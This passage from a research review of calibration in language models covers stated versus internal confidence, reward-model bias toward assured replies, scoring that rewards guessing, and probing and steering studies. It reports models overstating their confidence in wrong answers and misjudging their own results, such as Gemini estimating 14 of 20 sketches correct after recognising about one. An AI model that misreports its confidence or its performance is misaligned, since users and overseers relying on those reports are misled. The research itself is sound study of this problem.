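Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning. The AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, and that of the letter's token probability from 0.71 to 0.87. Token probability had the higher AUC for every model. The difference matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. For GPT-4, a cut-off on stated confidence that kept 70%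 of the right answers also let through 51% of the wrong ones, while a cut-off on token probability that kept 71% of the right answers let through 17% of the wrong ones.

Written reasoning can reverse the result for calibration. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama models reason before answering, stated confidence had the lower ECE in most cases. The reasoning had often already named the answer, so the final letter's probability meant little. Even without long reasoning, the evidence on calibration is mixed, since *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found a higher ECE for stated confidence in all its main models. Token probabilities are the better way to pick out doubtful answers when a developer can get them and the model answers directly.

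### Bunching at 85, 90 and 95%

Stated confidence often fails in a way that is easy to see in the data. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and states only three different values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 95% | 30 | 22 | 73% |

Average confidence is 90.5% and accuracy is 72%, so the model is overconfident by 18.5 points. The AUC is 0.51, because accuracy hardly differs between the three rows. If a developer sends every answer below 90% to a human checker, the checker reads 20 answers and finds 6 of the 28 errors. A random sample of 20 answers would contain between five and six errors on average.

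Xiong and colleagues found this pattern in all the models whose distributions they plotted. They report that most of the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. In the medical test, median stated confidence ranged from 90 for one Llama model to 100 for GPT-3.5. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

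Using only the top few confidence values does more harm than rounding to the nearest 5%, which moves a number by at most 2.5 points. A model that used all 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100 could still be well calibrated and discriminate well. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), four AI systems gave a confidence score of 8 or more to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers. Three of the four gave such scores significantly more often to right answers than to wrong ones, but the differences were too small to be of much use. GPT-4o, for instance, gave them to 99% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones.

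A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on *GSM8K*, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence gave no sign of which answers were wrong. Changing the prompt can also lower ECE without improving this separation. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on *GSM8K* from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. Calibration improved because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence, which was already high. Before quoting an ECE, an analyst should count how many different confidence values the model used and check the accuracy at each one.

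### Hard tests and easy tests

More recent models are still overconfident on average, but not on every kind of question. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Averaging their results over the 11 models for four of the tests gives a more detailed picture:

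| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from law school admission tests | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| Science exam questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |

Accuracy was 35 points lower on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, but stated confidence was slightly higher. Psychologists have known since the 1970s of a similar pattern, the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

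How hard a test is depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four of the models got at least 95% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, with an average confidence of 78%. If a developer switches to a cheaper model, accuracy may therefore drop much more than stated confidence does.

The effect appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less strongly than accuracy does, so it needs no special psychological cause. Suppose a model's confidence is 80% on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and changes by only half as much as accuracy. If accuracy falls to 40%, confidence falls to 60% and the model is overconfident by 20 points. If accuracy rises to 96%, confidence rises to 88% and the model is underconfident by 8 points.

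Ordinary tests are not ideal for studying this, because they differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built *LifeEval*, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the true probability for any guess:

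$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,\qquad S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here *a* is the age already reached, *k* is the guess and *r* is the permitted error in years. *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and *Sᵢ* is the chance of living from age *a* to age *i*. For example, a man has reached 90, and the invented death rates are 0.16 at age 90, 0.18 at 91 and 0.20 at 92. A guess of 91 with a permitted error of one year covers all three ages, so its probability is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 0.45. A model that states 60% is overconfident by about 15 points on this question. Other tests can't measure that gap from a single question, because it shows only whether the answer was right.

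With a permitted error of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. It is clear from the prompt that a 1-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. The models lowered their stated confidence for the narrower range, but not by enough.

The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were hardly more accurate, with an average true probability of 54.2% against 52.8%, so the difference in ECE came almost entirely from the confidence they stated. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Reasoning models also used a wider range of numbers, with multiples of five making up 61% of their stated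 values, compared with 91% for chat models.

Part of this advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had another model check replies for signs of specific values recalled from the life tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and half of those from o3, but almost none in those from the two Claude reasoning models. On the replies with no such signs, ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best chat model. Reasoning models therefore still have an advantage, but it is smaller and comes mainly from two models made by one company.

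It also doesn't extend to every task. Another test shows the model an answer, tells it the answer is its own, and asks how confident it is. About half the answers are false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the 11 models. OpenAI's o3 had the best ECE on that test, at 0.02, but it was underconfident on easy material, stating 83% confidence on science questions it got right 98% of the time.

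### ConfidenceBench and its random baseline

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question has four options, and the prompt explains that 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess.

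The benchmark uses the Brier score and compares it with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks an option at random and states 25% confidence. A quarter of the picks are right and score (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 each, while the rest are wrong and score 0.25² = 0.0625 each, which averages to 0.1875. Higher scores are worse, and five of the 15 models scored above the baseline. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.213 even though it answered 69% of the questions correctly.

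The baseline is less useful for comparing good models, because a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without knowing which of its answers are wrong. A stricter comparison is with a model that has the same accuracy and states that accuracy as its confidence every time. Its Brier score is accuracy times one minus accuracy, which is the last column here:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence |
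|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best score, but Claude's confidence numbers contribute about twice as much to its score as Gemini's do, and Gemini's score depends more on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better by stating 58% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although one of the newest models tested, would have scored far better by always stating the same number. Nearly all its stated values were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

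The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it cannot show that models have matched people in general. The benchmark is also small, and one person wrote all the questions. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right much more often than that, possibly because some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the author intended.

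GPT-5 was tested at three settings that differ only in how much the model reasons. It scored 0.141 at the lowest setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the highest. Some extra reasoning seems to have helped, but the difference between the standard and highest settings is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Judging a finished task

People can often judge their performance better after a task than before it, even if nobody tells them their score. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can do the same. In one study, people and models guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. They got feedback on five practice sketches but not on these 20. They predicted their score before the main round and estimated it afterwards.

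| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates of their scores became slightly more accurate, while both models' estimates became less accurate. Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

In two later studies with trivia questions, Claude Haiku's estimates were closer to the truth after the task than before, and Claude Sonnet's were closer in one of the two. People did not improve significantly in either study, and in the first they became so underconfident that their average estimate was below the score expected from coin-flipping. These results complicate Bittel's claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, that only the humans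 seemed able to adjust. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their results differ too much to predict what a newer model would do.

Gemini's confidence in individual sketches was more useful than its estimate of the total. Its AUC was 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people, though the 0.74 is uncertain because Gemini gave so few correct answers. Someone using such a model on a long task would learn more by asking for its confidence in each answer than by asking at the end how well it had done.

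## Why stated confidence departs from internal confidence

A model can be close to guessing by every internal measure and still write that it is 95% sure, or give its answer with no hint of doubt. Researchers have proposed four main causes. Several may affect the same model at once, but each implies a prediction that researchers can test separately.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Human raters prefer assured replies, and post-training teaches the model to write them | Stated confidence rises during RLHF |
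| Tests give nothing for "I don't know", so training rewards guessing | Giving credit for "I don't know" makes the model decline questions it would get wrong |
| The model commits to an answer and then writes text that supports it | An answer gets more confidence when it is the model's own |
| The model has a usable internal estimate but doesn't use it when stating its confidence | Activations predict errors better than stated confidence does |

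### Raters and reward models

In RLHF, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would choose. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to reject hedged replies, the reward model gives those replies low scores and the language model stops hedging, even if its internal confidence hasn't changed.

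Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias at each stage. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before RLHF wrote more hedges than phrases of certainty such as "I'm certain", and the RLHF versions did the opposite. An open-source reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In that reward model's preference data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones.

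Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore penalised doubt but did not reward explicit certainty, so RLHF should mainly produce plain statements. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they gave nine models *MMLU* questions with an ordinary prompt, as only 5% of the answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt.

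Readers take plain statements as confident. In a game about little-known capital cities, 25 people saw the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on phrases of certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. In a longer version with feedback, one group encountered five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. Its accuracy was 76% in those rounds and 86% in the later ones, when the phrases again matched the answers' correctness. A group that saw matching phrases throughout averaged 97%. A rater who compares two replies once does not experience this loss of accuracy.

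Hedged texts may also be worse texts, which weakens the evidence from the preference data counts. The nine models' answers were right 32% of the time when they contained hedges and 53% of the time when they contained phrases of certainty. If the texts that raters compared followed the same pattern, raters who simply preferred correct answers would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having reward models score the same reply with either a high or a low confidence score added. The models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether or not raters had originally chosen the reply.

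This preference can shape training only if replies contain confidence scores, and ordinary preference training rarely asks for them. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with ordinary prompts and also with a confidence request added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. For a model that is overconfident at every level, accuracy plus ECE equals average stated confidence. Applied to their results for direct answers, this gives the following estimates:

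| Test | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CommonsenseQA* | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| *SciQ* | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| *TruthfulQA* | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Professional subjects in *MMLU* | 91% | 91% | 100% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. Stated confidence rose to almost 100% on every test, and AUC was close to 0.5. But most of the overconfidence was there before RLHF, when the model's AUC was also low, between 0.52 and 0.61 on the six tests. Some of that early overconfidence may come from the model imitating how people talk about confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suggested.

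Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, RLHF lowered ECE in nine of 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose more than stated confidence did. For Mistral-7B answering directly, it raised ECE on five of six tests, by less than 0.02 each time.

They also tried to remove the bias. One method retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on chosen replies and low ones on rejected replies. The other keeps the reward model and adjusts the reward:

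$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, *r̄* is a running average of such rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 0.4 when the average is 1, stating 90% confidence gives a reward of −0.08 and stating 10% gives 0.88. On *CommonsenseQA*, ECE was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. AUC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 in all three cases. Removing the bias made the model less overconfident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the poor discrimination needs another explanation.

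### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it scores about 68 and makes 32 errors. If it declines the 40 uncertain questions, it scores 60 and makes no errors. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, *WildBench*, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I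 don't know" below an answer with invented details.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points (the paper lists it as 2, which doesn't fit its formula). In the example, the model that answers everything would then score 68 − 96 = −28, while the one that declines the uncertain questions would still score 60.

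Kalai and colleagues explain why models give wrong answers in the first place. They prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at judging whether statements are valid. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model can only memorise. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual scoring discourages declining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Checking consistency across samples would have revealed uncertainty that the answers didn't express.

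Experiments that change the scoring support this account. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B earned a full point in training for answering correctly or explicitly saying it was uncertain, and nothing for a wrong answer. It had rarely declined questions before, but after training it declined 55% of those in *PopQA*, a set of factual questions. Right answers fell from about 22% to 18% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from nearly 78% to 27%. Declining always earned the full point, so answering could never score higher. The model still mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which suggests that it was using an internal estimate of its accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining also reduced wrong answers, with little loss of performance in larger models.

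These results show that rewards can change how often a model declines to answer, but not that right-or-wrong scoring caused the overconfidence in existing models. The theory is also better at explaining why a model doesn't say "I don't know" than why it says "I'm 95% sure". A multiple-choice test checks only the chosen letter, so hedging before the letter doesn't lower the score, and accuracy scores ignore stated confidence. Reasoning models are also difficult to explain with this theory. Their training relies heavily on right-or-wrong rewards, yet in the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, they stated much better calibrated numbers than chat models did.

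### Committing to an answer and then justifying it

Once a model has written "The answer is A", the most probable continuation is often an argument for A, because people who state an answer usually go on to defend it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this is why default explanations sound so confident. They compare the effect to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it.

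Their experiments can't test the idea. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the model's most probable option and asked for an explanation in a second prompt, so the answer was always fixed before the model explained it. They also suggest that RLHF could be the cause instead, since raters may prefer long, convincing explanations.

A better test is to present an answer to a model both as its own and as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) did this and found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The difference was largest for a group of wrong answers that got close to 0% confidence as the user's but up to 60% as the model's own. This supports the idea that committing to an answer raises confidence, but it doesn't show that writing a justification does.

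In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose suggestibility instead. When a model is uncertain, it may rely on whatever claim the prompt contains. Asking how confident it is that an actor was born in 1980 would then make 1980 seem more likely. Suggestibility alone can't explain the low ratings for wrong answers that came from a user, because the prompt contained those claims too.

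*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) identifies "answer-independence", where stated confidence fails to take account of the answer the model gave, as a main cause of overconfidence. This fits badly with the commit-then-justify hypothesis, because a model that states about the same confidence whichever answer it has given can't be basing that confidence on the case for a particular answer. The finding is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which giving any answer at all raises confidence. The hypothesis may also still hold for the assured tone of default explanations, since the finding concerns only confidence ratings, and an explanation of why A is right depends on the answer being A.

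Models can also state high confidence before they have given an answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were of solving a problem and told them not to solve it. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 88%. Committing to an answer may raise stated confidence, but it can't be the only reason stated confidence is high.

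### A signal that does not reach the text

The remaining explanation is that a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but the process that writes the confidence number makes little use of it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.55. The entropy of its first-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.70, and a probe on its activations reached 0.81. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that overstatement was worst where accuracy was low and the first-token probabilities were spread out, so the uncertainty was detectable inside the model.

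Miao and Ungar looked for the reason in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions, and three kinds of prompt:

- a solve-only prompt, which doesn't mention confidence
- a rate-only prompt, which asks for a confidence rating but no solution
- a joint prompt, which asks for a rating and then a solution

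They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. One probe used activations from the solve-only prompt to predict accuracy, which they measured by sampling 50 answers to each question. A second probe used activations from the rate-only prompt to predict stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%.

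Each probe is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(w_a,w_c)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

Here *w*ₐ is the weight vector of the accuracy probe and *w*ᴄ is that of the confidence probe. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Changing the activations along the accuracy direction would therefore barely change the predicted confidence.

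A low cosine is limited evidence that the two quantities are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The quantities might also overlap along other directions. To test this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed each set from the activations. Without the ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Without the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Miao and Ungar report this strong but incomplete separation for all three model families, though their detailed figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

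### When the model solves and rates together

Miao and Ungar then compared the rate-only and joint prompts using a simpler kind of direction, the average activations for high-confidence cases minus those for low-confidence cases. They computed an accuracy direction in the same way. With the rate-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21, so activations typical of high stated confidence somewhat resembled those typical of high accuracy. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15, so activations typical of high stated confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy.

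Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that hard problems produce strong effort-related activity, which the model mistakes for a sign that it is doing well. But the joint prompt told the model to give its rating before its solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have changed how the model represented its confidence, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

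### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes by using steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text. They built the direction from 11 versions of the rate-only prompt, some of which told the model to be cautious and others to trust itself. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. Because both averages came from the same question, the effects of its difficulty and topic largely cancelled out.

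On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 45% without steering. Subtracting the direction at a strength of 0.75 lowered the average to 18%, and adding it at the same strength raised it to 86%. A direction built from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on the other three datasets, though its effect on Qwen2.5-7B was small. Directions from base models also shifted the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not erased the direction. For the instruction-tuned Llama, subtracting the direction at a strength of 0.75 lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 11%.

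Miao and Ungar combined the probe and steering into a two-stage method:

1. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. A correction fitted on separate questions then calibrates the estimate.
2. A curve fitted on validation questions shows which steering strength produces that level of stated confidence on average. The software applies that strength while the model writes its rating in a separate pass.

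For example, if the probe estimates that Llama has a 29% chance of solving a problem, the software would choose a strength of about −0.5, which produced an average rating of 29% on the mathematics problems. The table shows how this affects ECE on those problems.

| Model | Unsteered ECE | Steered ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

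ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary ECE for single replies, because they measure the gap between the average of 50 stated ratings and the share of 50 sampled solutions that were right. Miao and Ungar also tested the answer's token probability, which had an ECE of at least 0.68. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so it can be a poor guide after a long solution. The high ECE therefore does not mean that internal confidence was useless.

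The steering results show that the accuracy estimate is in the activations and that a separate direction controls the stated number. They do not show that the model can connect the two by itself, because the probe supplies the estimate and the software sets the number to match. A developer who has the probe could show its estimate directly to the user. Steering also needs a separate pass for the rating. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was solving and rating in one pass, its accuracy fell as the steering got stronger.

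### Stored ratings and inflating circuits

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, take a more favourable view of stated confidence. They tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or forms it while answering and retrieves it later. In their main tests, Gemma 3 27B read a question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating.

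Activations depend only on the text so far, so those at the line break can't reflect the request that follows. Yet steering at the line break changed the rating, while doing so at the next token did not. Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the line-break activations in a high-confidence case with those from a low-confidence answer. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

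The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking attention from the final token before the rating to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, blocking that token's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. The evidence suggests that the model forms a confidence estimate from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it to write the rating. Tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results, though in Magistral the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

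Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer and doesn't just report how probable the words were. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well (AUC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUC 0.75), so some of the extra variance that the activations explain may be bias.

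When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other cases, high confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. This seems to conflict with the finding by Seo and colleagues that confidence does not depend on the answer. But removing all information about an answer is a much bigger change than replacing one plausible answer with another. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests how both findings could hold. It identifies a small set of components that inflate stated confidence and respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. A rating could then depend on there being an answer but hardly at all on its quality.

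Biased reward models might have produced those components, but *Wired for Overconfidence* leaves the comparison of base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions to later work. It also suggests that the components may be only part of a larger system for estimating confidence, in which case strong interventions on them could disrupt useful signals as well. It adds that its steering direction may be only approximate, in which case strong steering would magnify the error.

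Kumaran and colleagues' findings also differ from those of Miao and Ungar, who found that stated confidence and accuracy are almost unrelated inside the model. Timing may explain much of the difference. Gemma rated an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not yet attempted. *CALIBER* treats confidence before and after answering as separate quantities that need different training targets. To find out whether timing explains the difference, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model and questions.

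Stated confidence also depends on the form of the rating. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. A model that fails to express its uncertainty as a number may therefore still be able to express it in words.

### From small models to large ones

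Most of the evidence for an unused internal signal comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar say their results may not hold for larger ones. The two Gemma models suggest the problem may shrink with size. On questions from *TriviaQA*, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.55 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.71 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The best measure based on token probabilities exceeded this by 0.15 in the small model and 0.04 in the large one. The two studies used different prompts and token measures, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

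Outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so they rely on what these models write. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compared six combinations of model and test and found that stated confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better where accuracy was higher (rank correlation 0.71, *p* = 0.11). With only six combinations, this could easily be chance.

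## Measuring how accurate users think the model is

Researchers can measure internal and stated confidence without users, but to measure user confidence they have to show people real answers and ask how likely each one is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues did this for three models and compared people's ratings with the models' internal confidence in the same answers.

### The procedure

The method has four steps:

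1. Read the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen answer letter, and for short-answer questions it is P(True).
2. Prompt the model again to explain the answer it chose. The prompt states the answer and asks for an explanation that includes it, without mentioning uncertainty.
3. Show a participant the question and the explanation, but not the internal confidence.
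4. Ask the participant for the probability that the model's answer is right.

After rating a multiple-choice answer, participants chose an option using the explanation and their own knowledge. The researchers left out this step for the short-answer questions so that participants wouldn't be tempted to look up the answer.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each had their own set of 350 *MMLU* questions, 35 from each of ten topics. The 336 short-answer questions came from a sample of 5,000 *TriviaQA* questions. The paper says GPT-4o answered them, but the researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. For all three sets, the researchers chose questions so that internal confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. This gave them plenty of doubtful answers to compare, but made the models less accurate than they would be on a random selection.

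Experiments 1 and 2 had 301 participants in total, all native English speakers living in the United States, and each person rated 40 answers. The 122 participants in Experiment 1 saw default explanations, while the 179 in Experiment 2 saw explanations that varied in wording and length.

### Results for default explanations

| Model and questions | Internal ECE | User ECE | Internal AUC | User AUC |
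|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| gpt-4o-mini, short answer | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but 0.02 for the short answers. On the short-answer questions, the model's and users' errors were similar in size but differed in direction. The model's internal confidence was somewhat too low. A second measure, which counts only overconfidence, was 0.084 for users and 0.008 for the model, so at least half of the users' ECE came from ratings that were too high.

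The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. Participants' ratings were only slightly better than guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues calculated AUC for each participant and averaged the results, but they pooled everyone's ratings to calculate ECE because 40 ratings per person were too few for individual ECEs. If one person's 80% ratings are right every time and another's are right 60% of the time, the pooled ratings can look perfectly calibrated. Individual users may therefore be worse calibrated than the table suggests.

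The paper's AUC formula gives no credit for ties. If the calculation followed that formula and a tenth of each person's pairs were tied, the users' AUC should be 0.05 higher. The discrimination gaps would still be 0.09 to 0.14.

### What participants had to go on

Most participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the answers. At the end of the study, they estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. For the ten *MMLU* topics, the median estimates ranged from 30% to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. These estimates were realistic, since an earlier study found that online workers without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on such questions.

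People who thought they knew more about a topic were no better at judging the model's accuracy on it. Steyvers and colleagues split the ratings of GPT-3.5's answers by whether the participant expected to score above or below 50% on the topic. AUC was 0.600 in the higher group and 0.579 in the lower one, and ECE was 0.289 and 0.292, respectively. Neither difference was convincing, and the PaLM 2 results also showed no effect of expertise.

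When participants chose an option themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. That 6-point difference, on 18% of questions, lowers overall accuracy by about one point. This fits the overall results, in which participants scored 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2.

The ratings therefore depended mostly on the explanations. A doctor reading a medical answer could check the reasoning and might achieve an AUC above 0.6. Self-rated expertise is a poor way to test this, because someone can expect to get 60% of high-school physics questions right without having a physicist's knowledge.

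### The effect of sampling evenly

UC Irvine said the study showed that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The way the researchers chose the questions makes that conclusion less certain. The table shows each model's results on all the questions it answered and on the subset that participants saw.

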